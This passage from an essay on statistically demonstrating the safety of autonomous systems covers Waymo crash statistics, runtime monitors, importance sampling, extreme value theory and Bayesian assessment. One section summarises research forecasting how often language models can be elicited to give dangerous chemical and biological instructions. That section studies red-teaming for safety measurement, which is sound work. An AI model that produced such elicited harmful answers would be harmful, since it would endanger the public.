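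Waymo has since covered the shorter distance. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total above 300 million in October.

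This record supports strong claims about harms that are not extremely rare. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. Independent figures are also favourable, though less so. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers across four cities, but higher in Austin.

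Even this fleet has not driven enough miles to demonstrate a strict limit on deaths alone. At RAND's assumed speed, 271.3 million miles take 10.9 million hours. If nobody had died in that time, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.8 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, almost three times the EU's indicative value of 10^-7. Demonstrating the EU value would take 750 million miles without a death, and the fleet would reach that mileage in late 2028 at its current pace.

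None of this evidence was available before the cars went into service. They were carrying passengers among other road users, so people were exposed to the risk while Waymo was measuring it. Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by the methods in its safety case.

The total also combines many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer warns that the software and vehicles keep changing and may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered an active construction closure. Corrections made after similar incidents in May had evidently not solved the problem. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its comparison with human drivers would not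 have included them in any case, because it counts crashes and its benchmarks exclude freeways.

### Splitting the rate between two channels

Engineers usually try to avoid an impossible test by adding a second channel, which is another function that can prevent the harm by itself, such as a runtime monitor. Suppose the warehouse operator tolerated only 10^-8 serious injuries per hour instead of 10^-6, so that the target for unsafe commands fell to 10^-6 per hour (illustrative figures). With a monitor,

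unsafe commands that reach the motor = unsafe commands issued × share that the monitor misses.

If the monitor misses at most 1% of unsafe commands, the AI function may issue up to 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour. Testing the function then takes 30,000 hours instead of 3 million. The fault tree must not count the monitor a second time as a safeguard between an unsafe command and an injury.

But someone has to show that the monitor misses at most 1% of unsafe commands. By the zero-failure rule, it must block 299 unsafe commands without missing any. An AI function that issues 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour would need 3 million hours to produce that many, which is as long as it would take to test the whole system directly.

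Dividing the target differently does not shorten the test if the tester waits for real unsafe commands. If the monitor may miss a share m of unsafe commands and the AI function may issue them at a rate of λ per hour, the tester needs about 3/m unsafe commands, and one arrives every 1/λ hours on average. The test therefore takes about 3/(mλ) hours, which depends only on mλ, the target for the whole system.

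Testing takes less time because a tester can inject unsafe commands, overwriting the AI function's output with a speed that is too high and checking whether the monitor blocks it. Doing this 299 times might take a few days. If the operator accepts the system only when both tests succeed, the confidence remains 95%, because a system with a rate above 10^-6 must exceed at least one of the two limits. This assumes that the monitor misses real unsafe commands no more often than injected ones.

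The speed function with two blind spots shows how that can go wrong. About three quarters of its 0.97 × 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour involve a person crouching behind shrink-wrapped pallets, and the rest involve low sun. A monitor with a laser scanner would still work in low sun, but it might not detect a person behind the pallets either. If testers injected all 299 excessive speeds while a person was in plain view, the monitor could block every one. In use it would miss three quarters of the unsafe commands, and 7.2 × 10^-5 per hour would reach the motor, 72 times the target (all figures illustrative).

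### Injected errors and real ones

An experiment with monitors for aircraft landings shows how large the difference can be. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find the runway in images taken during the approach. They added three monitors, each of which can reject an image or the network's result:

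- A position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach path.
- An image monitor compares properties such as brightness and the amount of edges with those of the training images.
- A network monitor compares values inside the network with those typical of correct detections.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. Dario and colleagues also made altered copies with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. These are the results for the image monitor:

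| Test images | Share the network got wrong | Share of wrong results rejected | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, mildest level | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| Noise, mildest level | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| Defocus blur, middle level | 42% | 100% | 100% |

If the testers had judged this monitor on images with mild noise, they would have seen it reject about 700 wrong results and miss at most one. If the images were independent, that would be enough to claim a miss rate below 1%. But the monitor caught those errors only because it rejected almost every noisy image. On the unaltered images, it missed 80% of the errors, which is hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random.

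The three monitors together rejected 48% of the wrong results on unaltered images and 39% of the correct ones. Some of the rejections are intentional, since the position and image monitors are supposed to reject unfamiliar conditions even when the network can handle them. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

Monitors with these results would help the warehouse very little. If they missed 52% of unsafe commands, a system target of 10^-6 per hour would allow the AI function 1.9 × 10^-6 unsafe commands per hour, and testing it would still take 1.6 million hours. The trucks would also keep stopping for no reason, which would pressure the operator to make the monitors less sensitive.

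### Why channels fail together

The hope that two channels will rarely fail at once is older than machine learning. In multiversion programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with a probability of

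3p² − 2p³.

Butler and Finelli work through a case with p = 10^-6 and one input per second. The formula gives a failure probability of about 10^-8 in an hour, which is too low to demonstrate by testing the system as a whole. Without the assumption of independence, they can say only that the probability is between 0 and about 10^-2.

In the best-known test of this assumption, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by others confirmed this. Engineers can separate hardware channels by giving them their own power supplies and housings, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and people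 who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

Two channels can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, and the AI function and the monitor each fail in 1% of hard encounters, independently of each other, and never in easy ones. Each then fails in one encounter in 100,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in 10 billion encounters, but the actual rate is one in 10 million, a thousand times as high. The monitor fails in only 0.001% of all encounters, yet it misses 1% of the AI function's unsafe commands. To find out how much a monitor helps, a tester must therefore measure how often it fails when the AI function has failed.

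A dependent second channel can still be worth having. In this example, the monitor reduces the rate of unsafe commands by a factor of 100, which is just enough to meet the requirement, because one joint failure in 10 million encounters equals 10^-6 per hour at ten encounters an hour. Calculating the reduction from the monitor's average failure rate would overstate it as a factor of 100,000.

A long test without a joint failure does not establish independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10^-5 times per hour. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about 10^-10 times per hour. If the true rate were instead 10^-7, a test of one system for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm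 independence for ultrareliable systems, although they can disprove it for less reliable ones.

Learned components add further common causes of failure. Two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data, even if different teams designed them. A monitor that uses another type of sensor and a conventional algorithm avoids this problem, but it may still fail in dust that affects both sensors.

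### Monitors based on proof

Instead of testing the monitor, engineers can make it simple enough for a mathematical proof. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over when the first is about to do something unsafe. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, extend a version of this design for cars whose AI fails to detect an obstacle. A separate safety layer searches laser-scanner data with a conventional algorithm, which is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

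y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. From this condition, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car will always be able to stop in time.

The guarantee is valid only if the sensors work and the obstacles stand still or move away. In the warehouse, a person who steps out from behind a rack violates the second condition. A person lying on the floor may be detectable only at short range, so the trucks would have to drive slowly. If more than 1% of unsafe commands occur outside these conditions, the proof alone cannot show that the monitor misses at most 1%. The operator would need to know the actual percentage, which again requires evidence about rare events.

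Such monitors also tend to stop the vehicle too often. To reduce these stops, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the AI's lane detection, so that it brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only releases the throttle. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified function from relying on unverified AI outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that this use preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct. They also prove that the safety layer must not use any output on which the AI's obstacle detection depends, because one fault could then disable both channels.

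Lane detection is permitted because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. Their failures are still not necessarily statistically independent, because both use the same sensor data and low sun could affect both at once. The AI might then miss a person while the safety layer, acting on incorrect lane information, only releases the throttle. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is higher than in the older design when both functions fail, but they exclude this case from the guarantee. They argue that a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous anyway. This is reasonable for a car on a road, but using the same approach in a warehouse truck would need its own justification.

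Simulator tests of the design replayed the AI's driving from an empty road with a parked obstacle added, as if the AI had missed it. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs. With either the older safety layer or the new one, the car never crashed, but it stopped and never finished the route. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished one run in ten with the older safety layer and seven in ten with the new one. Ten independent runs without a crash would show only that the crash probability is below 26% at 95% confidence, so the case for safety depends on the proof and its conditions.

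The remaining option is to require less of both channels. Butler and Finelli list this as one of two alternatives, along with giving up on demonstrating the rate by experiment, and find neither very appealing. Relaxing the requirement for an aircraft may simply mean accepting more crashes, but a warehouse operator can change the work instead. If people entered the trucks' aisles a hundredth as often, there would be about a hundredth as many unsafe commands towards them, provided the function handled the remaining encounters no worse. For illustration, if each truck went from meeting a person once an hour to once every 100 hours, the fleet would still record about 170 encounters a month, so the operator could soon check whether the new access rule was working.

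## Can simulation and selective sampling reduce the testing?

To demonstrate a rate of 10^-6 unsafe commands per hour, the warehouse trucks need 30 million encounters without a failure, which would take the fleet 15 years. If a computer can simulate an encounter in 30 seconds, 1,000 computers could simulate 30 million in about ten days. A target 100 times as strict would take them almost three years. All these figures are illustrative. Testers can save more time by simulating mainly dangerous encounters, but they then have to work out the failure rate in real use from those results.

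### Dangerous scenarios and failure rates

Makers of driverless cars already use scenario-based testing, in which they put the car through selected dangerous events, such as another car cutting in, instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice cannot yet support a claim about risk. Developers often stop testing once they have covered a planned set of conditions, but this coverage does not give a probability of crashing.

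Scenario tests may not be the fastest way to make a car safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing a few that cause a failure every five years, and ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures. Zhao and colleagues modelled both scenario testing and ordinary driving and found that neither is always better.

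Testers can estimate a failure rate from scenario tests if they know how often each scenario occurs in real use. Importance sampling is the standard way to do this.

### Importance sampling

The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are and then corrects for this with weights. If situation x has probability P(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, its weight is

w(x) = P(x) / q(x).

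After n runs, the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in failure, divided by n.

The speed function with two blind spots fails in 0.97 × 10^-5 of encounters. Suppose a person crouches behind shrink-wrapped pallets in one encounter in 10,000, and a person in dark clothes stands against low sun in one in 1,000. The function fails in some of these encounters. The tester simulates 10,000 encounters, 40% for each of the two situations.

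| Encounter (illustrative) | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crouching behind pallets | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.00025 | 4,000 | 288 | 0.072 |
| Dark clothes against low sun | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Everything else | 0.9989 | 0.2 | 4.99 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.097. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.97 × 10^-5, the correct value. With 298 failures, the standard error of the estimate is about 9%. Plain sampling would need 12 million encounters for the same precision, and 10,000 plain encounters would probably include no failures.

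### Failures in a neglected situation

The small standard error is misleading if the function also fails with every person on a kick scooter, who again account for one encounter in 10,000. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10^-4, eleven times the illustrative target of 10^-5. Nobody thought of scooters, so they fall in the "everything else" category, and there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 runs in that category includes one. In that case, the tester would report 0.97 × 10^-5 with the same standard error of 9%.

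If a scooter does appear, that one failure adds 5 × 10^-4 to the estimate, 50 times the target. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many tests. But a developer runs the test only once, and most tests would give a figure that is far too low.

The zero-failure rule gives a more realistic upper limit. With 2,000 runs and no failures, the failure probability in "everything else" could still be as high as 1.5 × 10^-3 at 95% confidence, 150 times the target. Bringing that limit down to 10^-5 takes 300,000 runs without a failure, as many as the ordinary test. Importance sampling can measure known dangers with few runs, but it does not reduce the testing needed to rule out unknown ones.

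Algorithms can help choose which situations to test more often. The method in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) starts with plain simulation of automated driving and uses the results to decide where to sample more. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds. Both methods base their sampling on earlier runs, so they may continue to undersample situations that never came up in those runs.

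### Experiments on automated driving

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole drives through simulated traffic. At each critical moment, the program picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others drive normally. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios P/q over its time steps. For example, if a simulated driver has a 50% probability of cutting in where a real driver would have a 0.1% probability, the manoeuvre contributes a factor of 0.002.

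Liu, Wang and colleagues report the results in a companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 laps in a simulation of a Michigan test site, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10^-3 per mile, about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

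Liu and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, often enough that plain simulation could measure the rate too, so it is not a demanding test of this claim. The speed-up would matter much more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash once in 330,000 miles.

The program also rates danger by how well a human driver would cope, so it does not focus on situations that are easy for people but hard for Autoware. In one such situation, a car slightly entered a roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path around it and got stuck. The fault still turned up in the varied traffic, and Autoware's developers fixed it after the testers reported it.

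*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) directly compares importance sampling with plain sampling in a simple model of one car following another. It calculates a set of safe starting conditions assuming the cars brake at 8 m/s², then tests that set with braking of only 3 m/s². A plain simulation with 10^8 samples gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The importance-sampling estimate quickly settled near this value, while a bound from plain sampling varied widely. This is good evidence that the method works when the model is simple and failures are fairly common. At a failure probability of 10^-7, the same kind of check would need about a billion plain runs to observe 100 failures.

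### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Subset simulation searches for failures gradually, so the tester does not have to know where they are. For the trucks, the simulator could record the stopping margin, which is the distance to the person minus the distance the truck needs to stop. A command is unsafe when this margin is negative.

The tester simulates 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. Small random changes to these, such as a person stepping out slightly earlier, produce 1,000 new encounters whose margins are all at least as small as the largest of the 100. The tester again keeps the smallest tenth and repeats the process. If a tenth of the encounters in the sixth round are unsafe, the failure probability is

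0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-6.

This takes 6,000 runs. If the runs within each round were independent, plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. The real saving is smaller because the runs descend from the same few encounters and so are not quite independent. All figures are illustrative.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, describes a method that learns from real data how often traffic situations occur and then applies subset simulation. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

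The method assumes that the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. This may not hold for a person crouching behind pallets. The truck keeps a comfortable margin if the speed function detects the person and never slows down if it doesn't, so there may be no encounters in between to guide the search. The search would instead concentrate on people who step out late.

Developers can also use recorded data to split the rate of a rare event into factors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses emergency brakes that activate for no reason. The rate of these activations is the rate of false collision predictions multiplied by the share of those predictions that trigger the brakes. If developers estimate each factor with 97.5% confidence, they can claim the product with at least 95% confidence. The share that triggers the brakes is difficult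 to estimate because it requires many false predictions. One proposal is to collect them by running the new software on recordings from older vehicles, but developers would have to show that these recordings lead to the same kinds of false predictions as new data.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three standard forms. A tester can fit one of these to the near misses and extrapolate to failures that have not happened yet.

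Suppose the trucks record 100,000 real encounters. The stopping margin is below 1.0 metre in one encounter in 100, below 0.8 metres in one in 1,000, and below 0.6 metres in one in 10,000. Each 0.2-metre reduction in the margin makes the event ten times as rare. If this pattern continues, the margin falls below zero in one encounter in 10 million, which equals 10^-6 unsafe commands per hour. The zero-failure test for that rate would need 300 times as many encounters.

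The extrapolation is sensitive to chance. Only ten of the encounters had a margin below 0.6 metres, and the number could easily have been five. With five, a tester who extrapolated from the last step alone would estimate a rate 16 times lower (all figures illustrative).

A more serious problem is the assumption that failures continue the pattern of the near misses. Late braking may follow such a pattern, but a truck that fails to detect a person does not brake for them at all. Its record can contain thousands of ordinary near misses that are no help in estimating how often this will happen.

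### Rare outputs of language models

Near misses can be measured more directly in language models. Their output is partly random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

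For each query with elicitation probability p, they calculate the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. For n queries in use, the forecast is the score at which

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b come from the fit. Converting this score back into a probability gives the risk of the worst query.

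Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders. If the 72% and the 1.7 orders cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

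The forecast was too low 34% of the time, so it does not work as a 95% upper confidence limit. A developer could add a safety margin, but it would have to be large to cover the worst errors. The method is more useful as a warning that a harmful answer may appear in use even if none appeared in the test.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experimenters sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In all the experiments, the simulated use was at most about a thousand times as large as the test. The queries for both also came from the same source, whereas real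 attackers change their queries when they learn what works.

### Adding up small cells

Some methods look at the input space itself. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide it into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The failure probability is then

λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i, summed over all cells,

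where Op_i is the probability that an input in real use falls into cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. They estimate Op_i from operational data and λ_i by testing random inputs within the cell.

Their simplest examples are points in a square, each with one of two labels. In the main example, points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so they use 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The table compares the resulting upper bounds with the error on ordinary test data.

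| Dataset | Error on test data | Upper bound from cells, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.53% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell estimates to the models' robustness, meaning small changes to an input rarely change the result. But the method assumes that the data it works with represent real use. If the test data do too, the test error also estimates λ, and the two figures should roughly agree. With sparse data, however, the test error is almost ten times the upper bound.

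A likely reason is how the method treats empty cells, which contain no labelled data. It takes the model's most common prediction in such a cell as the correct label. If the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts every answer as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the pattern in the table. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if the model does worse than guessing in some regions, and suggest that people could label more data there.

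For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the camera images of an underwater robot) to estimate how common the image is, and test only a random selection of cells. Within each cell they test, they use a form of splitting to find rare errors. These steps make the calculation feasible, but the compression adds the assumption that the numbers preserve what matters about the image.

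### Proving part of the input space safe

If a proof covers part of the input space, only the rest needs testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that does this for ordinary programs. It splits the inputs along the program's branches and uses an automated solver to check whether the result is always correct within each region. Where the solver finds no answer, DiSE runs the program on random inputs from that region.

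In one example, a safety monitor receives an input of 50 or more in 0.57% of cases. A single solver query proves that the monitor cannot fail on any input below 50, so each test on the remaining inputs provides as much evidence as 176 tests across the full range.

If the unproven region has probability w, and the permitted failure probability is τ, the number of tests without a failure for 95% confidence falls from 3/τ to

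3w / τ.

For τ = 10^-9, proving that all but a thousandth of the input space is safe reduces the number of tests needed from 3 billion to 3 million. If the unproven part is no larger than τ, no tests are needed.

In an experiment with a program that flags heavy server load, DiSE needed about 520 samples to decide whether the rate was above or below a given limit. When the limit was very close to the true rate, plain sampling could not decide with 200,000 samples. But the advantage depends on the program. On 126 small programs from a software verification competition, DiSE gave the narrower interval for 64 and plain sampling for 62.

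DiSE handles only programs that work with whole numbers, and it assumes that the input variables are independent and their distribution is known exactly. If inputs from the unproven region were ten times as common in use as the tester believed, the true failure probability could be ten times the claimed limit. A neural network that processes camera images is far beyond what DiSE can analyze, so for the trucks it could at most help with a simple runtime monitor.

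### The gap between simulator and reality

A limit from simulation applies to the simulated trucks. The difference between them and the real ones needs its own evidence, because

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability that the real truck fails where the simulated one does not.

Testers can measure the last term only with real trucks. Suppose they stage 300 randomly chosen encounters in the warehouse, recreate each one in the simulator, and never see the real truck fail where the simulated one succeeds. They can then say with 95% confidence that the last term is below 1%, but the stricter target is 10^-7 per encounter. Showing that the term is below that target would take 30 million real encounters without such a failure, as many as the test the simulator was meant to replace (all figures illustrative).

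Liu and colleagues support the realism of their simulated traffic by comparing crash rates. Simulated human drivers crash 2.93 × 10^-6 times per mile, and real ones in Michigan crash 3.00 × 10^-6 times. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the designers tuned the simulation to crash statistics. They adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook a nearby vehicle until the mix of crashes resembled the real one.

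The comparison also concerns human drivers, not Autoware. The simulator gave Autoware's planning software the exact positions of all road users, bypassing the sensors and perception, so the estimated crash rate leaves out every crash caused by failing to detect a road user. Both blind spots of the trucks' speed function are failures of perception, and such a simulator would put their rate at zero. Liu and colleagues name simulated sensor inputs and realistic human behaviour as the main sources of the gap. They also drove a real car with Autoware on a test track among virtual vehicles and saw similar crashes, but they bypassed perception there too.

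Zhao and colleagues say there is no rigorous method yet for translating a simulator's fidelity into a measurable risk. As a first step, they propose measuring how closely risk estimates from synthetic data match those from real data. Salako and Muhammad note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that importance sampling and similar methods typically depend on validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior assumptions. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary, provided that developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and do at least some real-world testing to validate it.

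It is more practical to validate the simulator on common events. The warehouse operator could check whether stopping margins have the same distribution in the simulator as in real encounters, separately for the loading door, narrow aisles and wet floors. If the distributions differ, the simulator is unsuitable for estimating rare failures. It may still be wrong about rare failures even if they match, for instance because its designers never modelled glare on a scratched lens.

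## Can evidence from before the test count?

Under the zero-failure rule, the warehouse trucks' speed function needs 30,000 hours (an illustrative figure) without an unsafe command, even if it has already done well in simulations and staged encounters. Bayesian inference lets the assessor count this earlier evidence. The assessor describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, then updates it with the test results to get the posterior. Unlike a confidence level, the posterior gives the probability that the system meets its target.

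### Updating a failure rate

For events per hour, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density at a rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) · e^(−bλ).

If k events occur in t hours, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + t. The prior therefore has the same effect as having already observed a events in b hours. For demands, a beta distribution works in the same way, with failures added to one parameter and successes to the other. Herd and colleagues' estimate for each driving situation is the mean of such a distribution.

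Suppose simulations suggest that the speed function's rate is around 10^-4 per hour, and the assessor chooses a = 1 and b = 10,000. The probability that the function meets its target of 10^-4 is then 63% before the test. After t hours without an unsafe command it is

1 − e^(−(10,000 + t) / 10,000),

which reaches 95% at 20,000 hours. The prior has replaced 10,000 hours of testing. If one unsafe command occurs during the 20,000 hours, the probability is only 80%, and the function needs 37,400 hours in total to reach 95% (all figures illustrative).

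The weakness is the choice of a and b. Simulations may support an average of about 10^-4, but they hardly justify the exact shape of the curve, and the answer depends on that shape.

### Priors that only look neutral

An assessor with no firm opinion might look for a prior that favours no particular rate, but several candidates exist and they give different results. The table applies four of them to the trucks, for rates of up to one unsafe command per hour.

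| Prior (illustrative) | Probability before the test that the target is met | Hours without an unsafe command for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Jeffreys prior (density proportional to 1/√λ) | 1% | 19,200 |
| All powers of ten equally likely, down to 10^-8 | 50% | 6,000 |
| All powers of ten equally likely, down to 10^-12 | 67% | 2,800 |

None of these priors is based on knowledge of the trucks, yet the longest test is more than ten times as long as the shortest. Treating all rates as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it gives the function only one chance in 10,000 of meeting its target. The last two rows differ only in the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. No warehouse test could establish which of those two limits is right, but choosing one over the other halves the length of the test.

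If many failures had been recorded, the data would outweigh the prior and the four results would nearly agree. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that with few or no failures, the assumptions hidden in a convenient prior can determine the result. They note that regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

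In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 10^-5 per hour". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement. The assessor bases their claim on the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion from the test results.

The version by Zhao and colleagues needs a goal ε that the developers were aiming for and the assessor's prior confidence θ that they achieved it. Their main theorem covers tests with and without failures. After n miles, hours or demands without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is never less than

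θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n], provided that p is greater than ε.

The worst-case prior behind this formula puts all its probability on two rates. It puts θ on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, because a lower rate would make a clean test more likely and the result more favourable. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because systems that narrowly fail to meet the claim are the hardest to rule out with a clean test. No probability lies between ε and p, because any there would support the claim.

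Solving for n gives the length of a test that reaches a probability c:

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

For the trucks, 80% confidence before the test that the rate is below 10^-5 per hour gives a test length of 17,300 hours. A function with a rate of 10^-5 has an 84% chance of completing the test without an unsafe command, and a function just above the target has an 18% chance. Weighting these chances by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.67 and 0.035, and 0.67 is 95% of their sum.

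| What the assessor can defend before the test (illustrative) | Hours without an unsafe command for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence in a rate below 10^-5 | 8,300 |
| 80% confidence in a rate below 10^-5 | 17,300 |
| 50% confidence in a rate below 10^-5 | 32,700 |
| 10% confidence in a rate below 10^-5 | 57,100 |
| 80% confidence in a rate below 5 × 10^-5 | 31,200 |
| 80% confidence in a rate below 9 × 10^-5 | 156,000 |
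| 80% confidence in a rate below 10^-4 | no test is long enough |

In the last row, the assessor's only prior belief is an 80% probability that the function meets the target, and testing never raises it. The worst-case prior places 80% of the probability exactly on the target and 20% just above it, and no test can distinguish the two rates. To gain anything from CBI, the assessor needs a reason to believe that the function is much better than the target requires.

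### The result for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to RAND's question of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They assumed that the manufacturer aims for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate.

| Method | Miles without a death for 95% |
|---|---|
| Classical test (RAND) | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence that the goal is met | 69 million |
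| CBI, 10% prior confidence that the goal is met | 476 million |

Under the formula, CBI needs fewer miles than the classical test once the prior confidence is above about 49%. The saving at 90% is large because the 69 million miles only raise the probability from 90% to 95%, and the assessor had to believe beforehand that the cars were probably 100 times safer than people. The table compares two decision rules rather than two answers to the same question, because the two kinds of 95% have different meanings.

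After one death, however, CBI with the same 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim that the rate is below 4.12 × 10^-9 per mile. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues also list a classical figure of 243 million miles, but it isn't comparable because it matches a test of a weaker claim, that the rate is below the human one.

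The 3.88 billion miles also depends on the lowest rate the assessor considers physically possible, which had no effect while there were no deaths. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at 10^-15 per mile because tyres and engines can fail in any car. After a death, the worst-case prior places the 90% at this limit instead of at the goal. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the cars being good. Raising the limit to 10^-12 reduces the formula's result to 2.2 billion miles, so an assessor who allows for extremely safe cars has to require a longer test.

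The worst-case prior also depends on the question. Suppose an assessor wants a cautious estimate of the trucks' *average* failure rate after 17,300 clean hours, again starting with 80% confidence that the rate is below 10^-5 per hour. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 20% at about 7.3 × 10^-5. If the assessor reuses this prior to check whether the trucks meet their target of 10^-4, they will seem certain to meet it, because both rates in the prior are below the target. With the correct worst-case prior, confidence that they meet it is only 95% (illustrative figures). Zhao and colleagues show that such mix-ups always err on the optimistic side.

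### Earning confidence in stages

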